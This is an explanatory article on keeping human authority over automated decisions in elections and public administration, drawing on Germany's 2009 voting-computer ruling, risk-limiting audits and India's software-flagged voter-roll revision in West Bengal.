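# People's final authority over automated decisions in elections and public administration

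## What it means for people to keep the final decision

Decision sovereignty is people's final authority over a decision that software makes, prepares or shapes, including the power to refuse, change or reverse it. The issue arises when election offices and public agencies use software to compare voter lists, check signatures on postal ballots, calculate welfare debts and select files for investigation.

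In an invented case that illustrates the definition, an electoral office compares its voter roll with the register of deaths. The software looks for entries that share a surname, a first initial and a date of birth, and it flags a woman who shares all three with a stranger who died in another town. (A flag is a mark that software uses to label a person or record as suspicious, which triggers a check or a penalty.) A clerk confirms the flag, one of 400 that day. The office writes to the woman's address on file, but she moved out in the spring. After fourteen days without a reply, the office removes her from the roll, and she finds out when she arrives at the polling station.

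People took part at every stage. Legislators had ordered the removal of dead voters, the clerk confirmed the match, and a colleague posted the letter. None of them checked whether this woman was alive. People would have kept the final decision if the clerk had been given a real chance to reject the flag, or if the woman could have got back onto the roll before the polls closed. Election officials in India have had to deal with far larger numbers of voters flagged by software.

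"Decision sovereignty" is a descriptive label with no legal force of its own. Laws use narrower terms. The EU's AI Act requires "human oversight", meaning arrangements that let a person understand, monitor, overrule or stop an automated system. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "human intervention" in certain automated decisions. An office could provide oversight by putting a competent supervisor over its software and still leave the woman at the polling station with nobody to appeal to.

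### Who holds the final say

Three parties can hold final authority over an automated decision. The official who decides holds it when he or she can depart from what the software proposes. The person affected holds a share of it through contestation, the right and practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed. The electorate holds it by choosing and replacing the people who write the rules.

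Saying that "a human" decides is not enough without saying which human and over what, because one party can have the final say while another has none. A clerk may be free to overrule the software in every case, yet voters may be unable to get through on the hotline to reach the clerk. A parliament may decide, after open debate, that a computer will set a certain fee by formula. The electorate has then exercised its authority through its representatives, although no official can change an individual charge. An official who ignored the formula out of sympathy would be overriding the electorate.

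When an election office wrongly removes someone from the voter roll, that person loses a say in choosing the legislators who could change the rule behind the removal, so the error harms the electorate as well as the individual.

Some defenders of human authority acknowledge that it has costs. In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) accept that a state also fails the public when it declines to use a capable system that would materially improve results. They base their case for human authority on accountability. For some decisions, which they call the "non-delegable core", a human must remain answerable however capable the software becomes. Unlike the argument that people should decide because they judge better than machines, this argument does not weaken as machines improve, but its defenders need to explain how anyone can answer for an output they cannot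 check.

### From decision support to a solely automated decision

Public decisions that involve software range from decision support, in which software scores, flags or recommends while a person formally decides, to solely automated decisions, which affect people without any human taking a meaningful part. Four ways of cleaning the same voter roll illustrate this range.

| Arrangement | What the software does | What the official does | If the official does nothing |
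|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Lists entries that resemble a death record | Investigates each entry and decides | The voter stays on the roll |
| Proposal | Proposes removal | Confirms or rejects | The voter stays on the roll |
| Removal unless stopped | Removes the entry after a set period | May step in before the period ends | The voter comes off the roll |
| Full automation | Removes the entry at once | Has no part | The voter comes off the roll |

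Formal descriptions tend to place a case closer to decision support than it is in practice. In the invented example, the office made proposals and the clerk confirmed them, which puts it in the second row. But a clerk with 400 flags in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If the screen shows only the surname, initial and birth date that produced the match, the clerk has no basis for disagreeing. A colleague who telephoned the voter and asked for a death certificate would give the same signature, so anyone who sees only the signature cannot tell whether the match was checked.

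Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, adds to the problem and can affect even a clerk who has plenty of time. Engin and colleagues therefore dispute the assumption, which they find behind "human in the loop" rules, that formal human presence satisfies accountability. They distinguish the basis on which an institution may act from its practical power to inspect, contest and adapt the systems it uses. The clerk in the example has the formal basis but not the practical power.

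Better evidence of how far a reviewer makes the final decision would include how much time the reviewer has, what information they see beyond the software's output, and what happens to reviewers who reject many proposals. The rejection rate also helps, but it is ambiguous on its own. A clerk who rejects one flag in a thousand may be confirming flags without checking them, or the software may be very good. Only an independent check of a sample of confirmed flags would show which is true.

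The distinction has legal consequences. Article 22 of the GDPR, for example, applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an authority has a reason to add a person's signature even if the signer does not review the decision.

### Self-determination, of a person and of a people

The claim that people should keep the final decision draws on two older ideas. Personal self-determination means deciding about one's own life and data. Collective self-determination means that a people chooses its own government and laws.

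The German Federal Constitutional Court connected the two in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983), which concerned a national census. The Census Act required residents, on pain of a fine, to answer questions about matters such as their religious affiliation, main source of income, journey to work and rent. It also allowed offices to correct the civil registers from the answers, and to pass individual records, without names, to ministries and municipalities. Several groups of citizens complained to the Court before the count took place.

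The Court held that individuals have the authority, in principle, to decide for themselves on the disclosure and use of their personal data. It called this "informational self-determination" and derived it from the constitution's protection of human dignity and free development of the personality. The judges reasoned that computers now let offices store details indefinitely, retrieve them in seconds and combine them into a profile that the person could not correct, so no item of data was insignificant any longer. They added that people who expect the authorities to record their attendance at an assembly may stay at home, and that democracy depends on citizens' participation.

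The state may restrict this right for an overriding public interest, through a clear and proportionate statute with organisational and procedural safeguards. The Court upheld the census questions, subject to additional safeguards, and allowed the sharing of data for scientific purposes. It struck down the comparison with the civil registers and the transfers to ministries and municipalities. The judgment therefore protects people against an office that collects information for one purpose and uses it for another, but it does not let them veto every official use of a record. Such reuse is a common way for an error in one database to affect decisions made with another.

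The best-known legal statement of the collective idea is the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), a treaty in force since 1976. Under Article 1, all peoples have the right of self-determination, by which they "freely determine their political status". Article 25 gives each individual citizen the right, without unreasonable restrictions, to take part in public affairs directly or through freely chosen representatives, and to vote in genuine periodic elections.

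In *General Comment 25* (1996), the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, describes the rights in these articles as related but distinct. It notes that individuals can bring claims under Article 25 through a complaints procedure attached to the Covenant. The woman who lost her vote would rely on that article. The Committee says that under Article 25, states may exclude a citizen from voting only on grounds that are objective, reasonable and laid down by law. They must take effective measures to ensure that everyone entitled to vote can do so, and there should be independent scrutiny of voting and counting, with access to judicial review or an equivalent process. Elected representatives must also in fact exercise governmental power. The drafters were not writing about software, but this last point extends to it, because voters cannot hold a minister to account for a decision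 that the minister had no means of influencing.

### What the Council of Europe's convention asks of states

A newer treaty applies these ideas to AI directly. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature on 5 September 2024. Article 5 requires states to take measures that seek to ensure that nobody uses AI systems to undermine democratic institutions and processes, including the separation of powers, judicial independence and access to justice. States must also seek to protect individuals' fair access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely.

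In its explanatory report to the treaty, the Council of Europe (2024) traces Article 5 to the assumptions that citizens have agency (the capacity to form an opinion and act on it) and influence (the capacity to affect decisions that others make on their behalf). A voter wrongly removed from the rolls loses this influence, though she can still form opinions.

Article 14 is more useful for individual decisions. It requires states to ensure that people receive enough information to contest decisions "made or substantially informed by" an AI system, and that they can complain to a competent authority. This wording covers far more than solely automated decisions, and a case would still be covered if a clerk had signed the decision.

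The treaty also leaves much open. States may meet their obligations with existing laws and choose how to address private companies that are not acting for a public authority. The Convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Its definition of AI matters most here, because the Council of Europe distinguishes AI from simpler software that executes rules written solely by people. A program that matches surname, initial and birth date appears to be software of that simpler kind, so the treaty might not help the voter. A crude rule can remove her as surely as a sophisticated model can, and decision sovereignty covers both.

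Under separate Council of Europe guidance on elections, voters should know when they are dealing with an AI system and should have accessible alternatives, such as a non-digital way to vote. The guidance also cites the European Convention on Human Rights, which already requires states to examine individual complaints about electoral rights effectively. That duty applies to elections for the legislature, and generally not to local elections, referendums or most presidential elections.

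The AI convention is not in force. It needs ratification by five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* entry in the Dutch government's Treaty Database lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member state, so all three required member-state ratifications are still missing. The treaty takes effect only after a further three-month waiting period, so even if enough signatories ratified it in December 2026, it would not enter into force before April 2027.

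### Five questions for any case

Principles at this level of generality fit almost any system. Five factual questions show who actually had the final decision in a given one.

1. **Who set the rule?** Legislators may fix the ground for a decision while an agency or a supplier fixes the criterion that the software applies.
2. **What does the software do?** It may list, score, propose or carry out.
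3. **Can a person depart from the output?** That takes authority, and also time and independent information.
4. **What is the default?** The default is what happens to the affected person if nobody intervenes.
5. **Can a reversal come in time?** A right of appeal is worth little if the decision has done its damage before anyone hears the appeal.

The German census illustrates the last of these. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, had asked for a clause requiring residents to answer even while an objection or court action was pending, because delay would spoil the count. A resident could have won a case long after handing over the data. The Federal Constitutional Court normally makes complainants wait until an authority acts against them, but it heard these complaints early under an exception for laws that force people into steps they cannot later undo. It also noted how quickly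 the state meant to enforce the census Act against everyone.

In the invented case, parliament set the rule that dead voters come off the roll, which is an objective ground laid down by law. Someone in the electoral office, or at the company that sold the software, decided that three matching fields are enough to presume a death. No legislator approved removing voters because their details resemble a dead stranger's. The software proposed the removal, and the clerk could formally reject it, but he had 72 seconds and no information of his own.

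The default changed when the clerk confirmed the flag. Before that, the woman would have stayed on the roll if no one had acted; afterwards, failing to answer a letter she never received was enough to remove her. She can still vote if the polling station lets her cast a provisional ballot, which officials set aside and count once they have confirmed her eligibility. Otherwise, a court can restore her name only for the next election. If the office had kept her on the roll until someone produced a death certificate in her name, she would have voted as usual even if the software had made the same false match.

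## Germany's 2009 ruling against voting computers

In the 2005 election to the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, about two million people in five states voted on computers that stored the votes and added them up. Two citizens objected that nobody could check the result independently of the machines. The Bundestag rejected their objections, and they complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. On 3 March 2009 the court held that using these machines had violated the constitution, but it let the election result stand (Federal Constitutional Court, 2009).

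### How the machines recorded and added votes

The Dutch company Nedap built the machines. A voter pressed the fields for a candidate and a party on a keypad laid out like the official ballot paper, and read the choice on a small display. The machine wrote the vote to a removable memory module, the "electronic ballot box". A control unit on the polling officers' table then added one to its count of voters, and the machine stayed locked until the officers released it for the next voter. After the polls closed, the software added up the votes on the module, and the machine displayed and printed the totals.

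The voter's only evidence of how the machine had recorded a vote was the display, which the same software controlled. If the program had shown one party and stored another, the voter would not have noticed. The polling officers could compare the number of votes with the number of people they had admitted, which would expose a missing vote but not one credited to the wrong party. The Bundestag pointed out that officials could print all the stored votes as ballot papers and count them by hand, but those printouts came from the memory module, so they would repeat any error in storing a vote.

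Officials could not be sure which program a machine was running. Each machine displayed checksums, numbers calculated from the program's code that should change if anyone alters it. One complainant objected that the installed program calculated these numbers itself, so a manipulated program could display the expected ones. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, described tests on a closely related Dutch model. It said that a person with brief training could swap a storage chip in under five minutes, and that altered software could reassign votes before storing them. The interior ministry answered that paper elections are also open to fraud and that an attacker would have to get past each local authority's storage and security arrangements.

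People made every decision that led to the machines' use. Parliament permitted voting machines by statute, and the interior ministry wrote the ordinance governing them. The ministry approved the Nedap models after the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt, Germany's national measurement institute, tested a sample. Towns then chose whether to buy them. On election night, however, the machine's total became the local result unless somebody objected, and nobody in the polling station had independent evidence to support an objection.

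### From democracy to a check that any citizen can make

The Basic Law, Germany's constitution, does not expressly state that elections must be public. The judges derived the requirement from its commitments to democracy, the republic and the rule of law.

The judges held, on democratic grounds, that the state's duty to run elections properly cannot by itself make the result legitimate. In a parliamentary democracy, the people rule by electing representatives, and the authority of every other office depends on that transfer of power. Voters must therefore be able to satisfy themselves that the transfer was lawful. Otherwise, they would have to take the authorities' word for how those authorities gained power.

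The judges also said that in a republic, elections are the joint concern of all citizens, so checking them must be a task for citizens too. Under the rule of law, they added, people can control the exercise of state power, including by election officials, only if they can see it.

The Court derived from these premises the principle that elections must be public. All essential steps must be open to public examination unless another constitutional interest justifies an exception. This openness matters most for casting votes and determining the result, although voters still mark their ballots in secret.

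The judges ruled that when elections use electronic machines, citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting "reliably and without special expert knowledge". They gave two reasons for applying this principle strictly to software. People without computing knowledge cannot see a calculation error inside a machine, and a single faulty or manipulated program can affect every machine that runs it, whereas falsifying paper ballots takes considerable effort and carries a high risk of discovery.

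Votes therefore must not be stored only in electronic memory once cast. Voters must be able to verify that the system has recorded their choice accurately, at least as the basis for a later recount. A message on a display or a printed total is not enough.

The Court then considered whether any competing interest justified an exception. It had accepted one for postal voting, which the public cannot fully observe, because postal voting helps more people to vote. Supporters of the machines said the devices prevented spoiled ballots and counting mistakes. The judges found that a machine could do this and still produce a separate record. Ballot secrecy did not justify an exception, since voters can check their own record without showing it to anyone. Speed did not justify one either, because the constitution does not require a result shortly after the polls close, and paper counts had usually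 produced a provisional result within hours.

### Why expert tests and official approval were not enough

The interior ministry argued that its safeguards worked together. The institute tested a sample machine, the manufacturer sealed the program chips, local authorities stored the equipment securely, and the law punished electoral fraud. The Bundestag added that people could presume a system worked once experts had examined it.

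The Court held that none of this could make up for the lack of a check by citizens. Experts test a sample long before the election, and only other specialists can judge their work. The ministry had refused to publish the test reports, citing Nedap's trade secrets. The judges found that even publishing the source code would help little, since most citizens could not evaluate it.

The judges did not find that the machines had miscounted, and even a flawless machine of the same design would have failed their test. The Court and the machines' defenders disagree mainly about whether an accurate count is enough. If it is, expert testing is good evidence, perhaps better than the word of a tired polling officer. But the Court also required that voters, including those on the losing side, have their own grounds for trusting the total, and expert approval gives such grounds only to people who already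 trust the experts. Like the accountability argument for human authority, this argument holds however accurate the machines become.

### Why the 2005 result stood

The Court upheld the statute that permitted voting machines but found the ministry's ordinance unconstitutional, because the ordinance did not limit approval to machines that citizens could check. It refused, however, to order a new vote in the affected constituencies. A remedy may go no further than the error requires, and the judges weighed the error against the interest in preserving an elected parliament. They saw no sign that the machines had malfunctioned or been manipulated, so they considered any effect on the distribution of seats marginal at most. They also took into account that officials had acted while the law was unclear.

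One complainant had argued against this reasoning in advance, saying that voters should not bear the burden of proof because the absence of a public check had made manipulation impossible to prove. The objection has force, because a lack of evidence means little when the machines could not have produced any. But if the mere possibility of error were enough, courts would have to unseat members of parliament without any reason to think they had lost.

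The ruling came three and a half years after the election, in the last year of the parliament's term, so it protected later voters but gave no second vote to the two million people who had used the machines. The Federal Constitutional Court went further in a separate case in December 2023, when it declared a Bundestag election partially invalid for the first time and ordered a repeat in the affected polling districts of Berlin.

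The judges left several questions open in 2009, including whether the Nedap machines met the ministry's own technical guidelines and whether any method without a readable paper record could satisfy the constitution. They did name some acceptable designs, such as a machine that prints a record for the voter to check before finally casting the vote, or a paper ballot that the voter marks and a digital pen or scanner also records.

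### Checking software against paper

These designs point to the main reply to critics of electronic counting, which is that software may count votes if people can check its total against paper. Rivest and Wack (2006) had already set out this idea in general terms in *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*, which calls a voting system software-independent if an unnoticed fault in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the election outcome.

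Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, explains the definition by imagining an attacker who can secretly replace all the software in a voting system. With paperless machines, the attacker could change the winner and leave no trace. With a scanner that reads paper ballots, the attacker could still make it report a false total, but it would not match the ballots that the voters marked. Rivest calls such a system "strongly" software-independent if people can also correct the outcome without holding the election again. Scanned paper ballots meet this stricter standard because a hand count supplies the correct result.

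Rivest also doubts that testing can replace such a record. Officials can run test votes on some machines during an election, but malicious code might work correctly unless it detects a signal from a voter. He therefore advises people to verify the election results instead of the voting system.

Software independence is a property of the design, so a system keeps it even if nobody looks at the paper, but the software's total then takes effect by default. Rivest therefore recommends an audit after every election, with a smaller one when the margin is large. A system that prints the ballot for the voter also depends on enough voters reading the printout.

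### How a risk-limiting audit works

A risk-limiting audit can check paper ballots without counting all of them. People draw ballots at random and read them by eye until they have strong evidence for the reported outcome or have counted every ballot. Stark (2022) defines the risk limit as the maximum chance that, if the reported outcome is wrong, the audit will fail to correct it before it becomes final. A 5% risk limit means that a wrong outcome has at least a 95% chance of being corrected, not that the reported outcome has a 5% chance of being wrong.

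Ballot polling, the simplest kind of risk-limiting audit, uses only the ballots and the reported result. *BRAVO*, by Lindeman, Stark and Yates, sets out the most widely tried method. Suppose officials report 55% for candidate A and 45% for candidate B. The auditors start with a score of 1. For each ballot they draw, they multiply the score by 1.1 (55 divided by 50) if the vote is for A, or by 0.9 (45 divided by 50) if it is for B. With a risk limit of 0.05, they stop when the score reaches 20 (1 divided by 0.05).

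To see why this limits the risk, suppose the candidates had actually tied. Each draw would then be equally likely to multiply the score by 1.1 or by 0.9, so on average the score would stay the same. The score would behave like the money of a gambler who starts a fair game with €1 and cannot borrow, and such a gambler has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever holding €20. If A had lost, the chance of reaching 20 would be even lower.

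If a sample of 600 ballots has 330 for A and 270 for B, the score is about 20.2, and the audit can stop. If it has 320 for A and 280 for B, the score is only 2.7, and the auditors must draw more ballots.

The average number of ballots that the auditors need, if the reported result is correct, is approximately:

**2 × ln(1/α) ÷ m²**

Here α is the risk limit, m is the margin as a fraction of the votes for the two candidates, and ln is the natural logarithm. Each ballot raises the logarithm of the score by about m²/2 on average, and the score must reach 1/α, so the formula divides ln(1/α) by m²/2. At a 5% risk limit, 2 × ln(20) is about 6. A 10-point margin needs 6 ÷ 0.01, or about 600 ballots, and a 2-point margin needs 6 ÷ 0.0004, or about 15,000.

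The formula does not include the size of the electorate and holds as long as the sample is a small share of all ballots. Many audits need more ballots than the average, so the average is a poor guide for planning. Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues (2018) simulated a closely related method in *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* and recommend sampling two to four times the average for a roughly 90% chance of finishing with the first sample. The last column of the table applies their sampling rates to an election with one million ballots.

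| Margin | Average ballots by the formula | Ballots for a 90% chance that the first sample is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 600 | about 2,000 |
| 5 points | 2,400 | about 7,000 |
| 2 points | 15,000 | about 40,000 |
| 1 point | 60,000 | about 142,000 |

For a 5-point margin, their simulations give the same 7,000 ballots whether people cast 100,000 votes or ten million.

Very close races need a full count. In a 2011 state election, the Greens beat the Christian Democrats in the Tübingen constituency by 30,500 votes to 30,479. For that margin, the formula gives a sample of about 50 million ballots, but people cast only 95,804 votes in the constituency, so the auditors would count them all by hand.

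An audit of this kind checks only who won, so it may confirm a result whose exact totals are slightly wrong. It also relies on the paper ballots, so if someone has removed or replaced some of them, even a perfect sample can confirm the wrong result. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) therefore recommends a "compliance audit" first, to check that the stored ballots are reliable enough to show who won.

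### Would such an audit meet the German test?

Ordinary citizens can follow much of a risk-limiting audit, watching officials draw the ballots and read the votes, and checking the multiplication. Ottoboni and colleagues note that people could, in principle, carry out their version with dice, a pencil and paper. In practice, Colorado's officials roll ten-sided dice in public and feed the numbers into a program that picks the ballots. Anyone with the same numbers can repeat that selection, but only people who watched the audit can confirm afterwards that officials examined the right ballots. *End-to-end verifiability* (2015) notes more broadly that the evidence may convince only those who observed the audit or trust its observers.

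Citizens must also accept that a sample of 600 ballots can be enough to confirm an election with ten million. *Voter Perceptions of Trust in Risk-Limiting Audits* (Dalela, Kulyk and Schürmann, 2021), a study of 105 US residents, found that participants felt less confident once they learned how few ballots an audit examines. The study measured how confident people felt, whereas the German Court asked whether citizens can check the count for themselves. Even so, people who do not understand why a sample is enough must trust a statistician, much as voters in 2005 had to trust the testing institute.

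Unlike the Nedap machines, an audited election leaves all the paper ballots for a doubtful citizen to examine. An audit would therefore probably meet the German standard if it supplemented a full count that the public can follow. The case for it would be weaker if it replaced that count, because citizens would then depend on a statistical argument at an essential step.

In the 2023 state election in Bremen, voters marked paper ballots, and teams of three entered the votes into a computer, with one person reading them aloud, another typing and a third watching. The screen showed running totals, and officials checked five randomly chosen ballots from each polling district. The Staatsgerichtshof der Freien Hansestadt Bremen (2024), the state's constitutional court, held that this procedure met the 2009 test. It relied on the surviving paper ballots, public observation of the counting, and a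 data file of the recorded ballots that citizens could obtain and add up themselves.

The citizen who brought the case found discrepancies with the official result. The software had lost 354 valid votes from five polling districts while transferring data from one program to another, too few to affect any seats. The five-ballot check covered only the typing, so it could not have caught this error. Such a check also does not limit risk, because the sample stays at five however close the race is. An earlier case before the Staatsgerichtshof der Freien Hansestadt Bremen concerned an election in which the counting boards chose the five ballots at their own discretion, which is an even weaker check.

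Cryptography could offer a check without readable paper. In *Öffentlichkeit vs. Verifizierbarkeit*, Henning, Demirel and Volkamer discuss systems that publish encrypted votes together with mathematical proofs that the count is correct. Before casting a real ballot, voters can test whether the system encrypts ballots correctly. A manipulated system would have had to alter 11 ballots to reverse the Tübingen result. If every voter had tested one of two ballots, the chance of altering all 11 undetected would have been about 0.05%. They regard such systems as suitable in general, and as more powerful in some respects than watching a paper count, but leave open how to make the proofs understandable to everyone. *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* (2026) is stricter, arguing that the 2009 test effectively rules out complex cryptography because voters need software to check the proof and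 must then trust that software.

### How Germany, the United States and India count now

Germans have voted on paper in every Bundestag election since 2005. The federal returning officer (Bundeswahlleiterin), who oversees national elections, stresses in *Voting machines* that the judgment is not a fundamental ban on voting computers. Election officials still use software in counting. Bremen's returning officer told the state's constitutional court in 2024 that every German state used electronic counting programs in its elections. He did not have the source code of Bremen's program, and nobody ran a technical check that the installed copy matched the certified version. Under the 2009 reasoning, the paper ballots matter more than either gap.

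In the United States, many voters mark paper ballots that scanners count, and some states audit the scanners. Colorado began routine statewide risk-limiting audits in 2017, and Rhode Island passed a law that year requiring them from 2020. Ottoboni and colleagues calculated that a 1% sample of the ballots would have had at least a 99% chance of confirming the 2016 presidential result in 42 states, if the reported margins were correct. Local officials still need help with the method. After a 2018 pilot in California, Verified Voting's *Orange County, CA* (2020) reported that the software was free but took some expertise to use.

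India's voters use electronic machines without a network connection, and a printer produces a paper slip for each vote. Since a Supreme Court order in 2019, officials have counted the slips from five machines in each assembly segment, the area that elects one member of a state assembly. This covers about 20,600 of 1.05 million machines, or 2%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) criticises the fixed number because it does not vary with the margin of victory. In a segment with 250 machines, for example, if someone altered 25 of them, a random draw of five would miss them all 59% of the time. If this happened in ten segments, the chance of missing the tampering in all ten would be below 1%. The rule is therefore likely to detect widespread tampering but could easily miss an attack on one close seat.

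In 2024, the Supreme Court also allowed losing candidates to request a check of the memory in 5% of the machines. Candidates who lost narrowly have the most reason to ask, so some of the checking goes to close races. A risk-limiting audit would do this automatically, because officials must count more slips when the margin is smaller.

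## India's voter-roll revision and the voters flagged by software

In June 2025 the Election Commission of India, the constitutional body that runs the country's elections, began registering voters afresh in the state of Bihar, an exercise it calls the Special Intensive Revision. That autumn it extended the revision to nine more states and three Union Territories, including West Bengal, which had 76.6 million voters and was due to elect a new assembly in April 2026. In West Bengal, software flagged 13.1 million voters as suspicious. Judges later removed 2.7 million people from the roll, and those whose appeals were still pending could not vote.

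Indian law makes an Electoral Registration Officer responsible for each constituency's roll, and only that officer may finalise it. Booth-level officers, who each look after the voters of one polling station, collect the forms. The Commission sets the procedure, and for this revision it also supplied the software.

### How the software produced a flag

The Commission used the roll from West Bengal's last intensive revision, in 2002, as its baseline. Voters who could trace themselves or a relative to that roll did not have to submit any documents. The Commission called this link "mapping". In October 2025 the Chief Election Commissioner, Gyanesh Kumar, said mapping would shift the burden of proof from citizens to the database.

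The 2002 roll existed on paper, mostly in Bengali. Computers read the pages and converted the names into English. Booth-level officers then typed in the links that voters had given on their forms, and the software compared each link with the converted roll. The Reporters' Collective, a group of Indian investigative journalists, found that the Commission had not tested the digitisation in detail in each state. A senior official told them he did not know whether it was 95% or 60% accurate. If the 95% refers to single characters, a twelve-letter name would come out entirely right only about 54% of the time.

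The software flagged a voter when the link broke one of several rules. The Commission called such cases "logical discrepancies". The Collective's list of these rules differs from the one in Hindustan Times' *Top court flags ‘logical discrepancy’ in West Bengal voter roll revision*.

| What the software checked | Flag according to The Reporters' Collective | Flag according to Hindustan Times |
|---|---|---|
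| Voters linked to one ancestor | More than six | More than six |
| Age gap to a parent | Under 15 or over 45 years | Under 15 or over 50 years |
| Age gap to a grandparent | Under 40 years | Under 40 years |
| Name | Relative's name differs from the old roll | Father's name differs between rolls |
| Gender | Does not fit the voter's name | Differs from the 2002 roll |
| Voter over 45 who is missing from the 2002 roll | Not listed | Flagged |

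Officials in Uttar Pradesh gave The Reporters' Collective yet another set of thresholds, a minimum age gap of 18 years to a parent and 50 to a grandparent. Nobody outside the Commission can determine which thresholds applied. The News Minute's *ECI has no record of what constitutes 'logical discrepancy' in SIR* reports that a campaigner requested the definition under India's freedom-of-information law. The Commission answered in August 2026 that it did not hold the information and that state offices might. Parliament had authorised special revisions of the roll, but no published order set the age gaps or the limit on descendants used to flag voters.

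On 24 November 2025 the Commission told the Supreme Court that a different program, which searches for duplicate voters, varied in accuracy and had wrongly flagged many people as duplicates. The Collective found that the Commission switched that program back on eight days later. The Commission then introduced the mapping checks only days before several states were due to finish collecting forms. Officials received no written instructions for either program.

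### One surname, two correct records

The surname Xalxo is common among the Oraon, a tribal community near West Bengal's border with Jharkhand. Suppose a voter named Xalxo gives her father as her link to the 2002 roll. The old roll has his surname in Bengali script, and her form has the family's English spelling. The software converts the Bengali by sound to "Khalkho" and flags her because this doesn't match "Xalxo".

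Neither record contains a mistake. The mismatch arises in the conversion, so the voter cannot remove it by correcting a record. An identity card in the name of Xalxo only repeats the spelling that failed to match. Allowing for typing errors would not help much either, because turning Xalxo into Khalkho takes four changes to a five-letter name. The software would have needed a list of equivalent spellings.

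The Reporters' Collective describes the same problem in families that have shortened Mohammed to Md or Sheikh to Sk, or changed Chattopadhyay to Chatterjee. It found many flags in Malda and Murshidabad, Muslim-majority districts on the border with Bangladesh, where few voters had lacked a link to the old roll. Spelling differences could explain some of this pattern, and the pattern alone does not show that anyone chose the rules to produce it. The limit on descendants would also flag voters from ordinary families. A man with three children and six grandchildren exceeds it if all nine name him as their link.

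A booth-level officer who knew the Xalxo family could have resolved the flag in seconds. One officer said that half of the voters summoned in his area could have stayed at home if he had been allowed to choose. Another told the Collective that he had sent a notice to everyone with a discrepancy, even of a single syllable, because he would "not risk it". An officer might be blamed for letting an ineligible voter through, while the voter had to deal with an unnecessary summons.

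### From 13 million flags to 2.7 million removals

The draft roll of 16 December 2025 left out 5.8 million of the 76.6 million names, which officials attributed to deaths, moves, absences and duplicates. The voters flagged by software were a separate group who were still on the roll. Their number changed as the Commission adjusted the software, and there is no public record of how it resolved the more than three million flags that disappeared by early January.

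| Date | Stage | Number of people or cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 2025 | Voters flagged for logical discrepancies | 13.1 million |
| 2 January 2026 | Voters still flagged | 9.5 million |
| 24 January | Summonses prepared, including for voters with no link to the 2002 roll | over 15 million |
| 28 February | Voters "under adjudication" on the published roll | 6.0 million |
| Early April | Voters kept by judicial officers | 3.3 million |
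| Early April | Voters removed by judicial officers | 2.7 million |
| 21 September | Appeals decided, out of 3.8 million | 126,194 |

Officials summoned more voters than the software had flagged because they also called in those who had no link to the old roll. On 29 December the state's Chief Electoral Officer had admitted to "sporadic errors" in converting the 2002 roll and let local officers excuse such voters if they found the name on the paper copy. One registration officer told the Collective that he summoned them all anyway. Voters had to come to a hearing with documents or send a representative, and by 24 January only about three million had attended.

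On 20 February the Supreme Court moved the unresolved cases from the registration officers to about 700 judicial officers (lower-court judges). The Indian Express, in *Missing in Election Commission affidavit*, reports that the Court cited the lack of trust between the Commission and the state government, which an opposition party then led.

### Seconds per case

The Commission had told the Supreme Court that notices were not generated automatically and that registration officers signed each one "after application of mind". But two officers interviewed by the Collective, one in Kolkata and one in Nadia district, said that they and a few deputies signed 4,000 to 5,000 printed notices a day.

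An officer with 4,000 notices to sign in an eight-hour day would have 7.2 seconds for each, a tenth of what the clerk in the invented case had. If the officer shared the work equally with three deputies, each signer would have about 29 seconds per notice. Two anonymous interviews are weak evidence for a whole state, but the pace estimated from the state totals is similar. Fifteen million summonses across 294 constituencies is about 51,000 for each registration officer. Over the four weeks from 27 December to 24 January, with no day off, that is 1,800 a day, or 16 seconds each.

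A senior official in the state office said that officers opened the Commission's software, saw how many notices it had generated for an area and gave the command to print them. He said that whether this counted as an application of mind was "a question of degree". Automation bias may have played a part, but the officers had too little time to disagree with the software even if they had doubted it.

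The Commission could reply that a notice only starts an inquiry, so a hasty signature does little harm if the hearing is thorough. Its statement to the Court also relied on the booth-level officers, whose information reached the registration officer through an app. But officials at several levels told the Collective that booth-level officers were not free to drop trivial flags, which weakens this defence.

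The judicial officers had more time. Six million cases divided among 700 officers is about 8,600 each. Over six weeks without a day off, that is 204 cases a day, or 141 seconds per case in an eight-hour day. If each voter had submitted five documents, an officer would have faced about 1,000 documents a day, with 29 seconds for each. At a hearing on 13 April, the Supreme Court's judges noted that the officers had worked through thousands of documents, and said they would rate even 70% accuracy as "excellent". That figure was not a measurement, but an error rate of 30% would mean 1.8 million wrong decisions.

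These reviewers often departed from the software, keeping 55% of the voters whose flags had not been cleared earlier. It is less clear how carefully they examined the other 45%. In October 2026, five removed voters asked the Supreme Court to speed up their appeals, claiming that judicial officers had excluded them without notice or a reasoned order, as Jain (2026) reports in *SIR-Deleted Voters Move Supreme Court For Expeditious Disposal Of Appeals*.

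### An appeal that began after the roll had closed

The Supreme Court ordered an appeals procedure on 10 March, and ten days later the Commission named 19 tribunals, each with one retired High Court judge. The tribunals started work on 13 April, too late to change the roll. It had been frozen on 6 April for the 152 constituencies that voted on 23 April, and on 9 April for the rest.

Appellants asked the Supreme Court to move the freeze date so that they could vote if they won. On 13 April the Court declined and sent them to the tribunals, saying that "necessary consequences" would follow if their appeals succeeded. This was little help because the election was held ten days later. Removed voters stayed off the roll by default, so a delay by the tribunals had the same effect as a ruling against them.

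One exception was Motab Shaikh, a Congress politician whose name officials had also deleted. The Supreme Court ordered his reinstatement, and he then won the Farakka constituency by about 8,000 votes.

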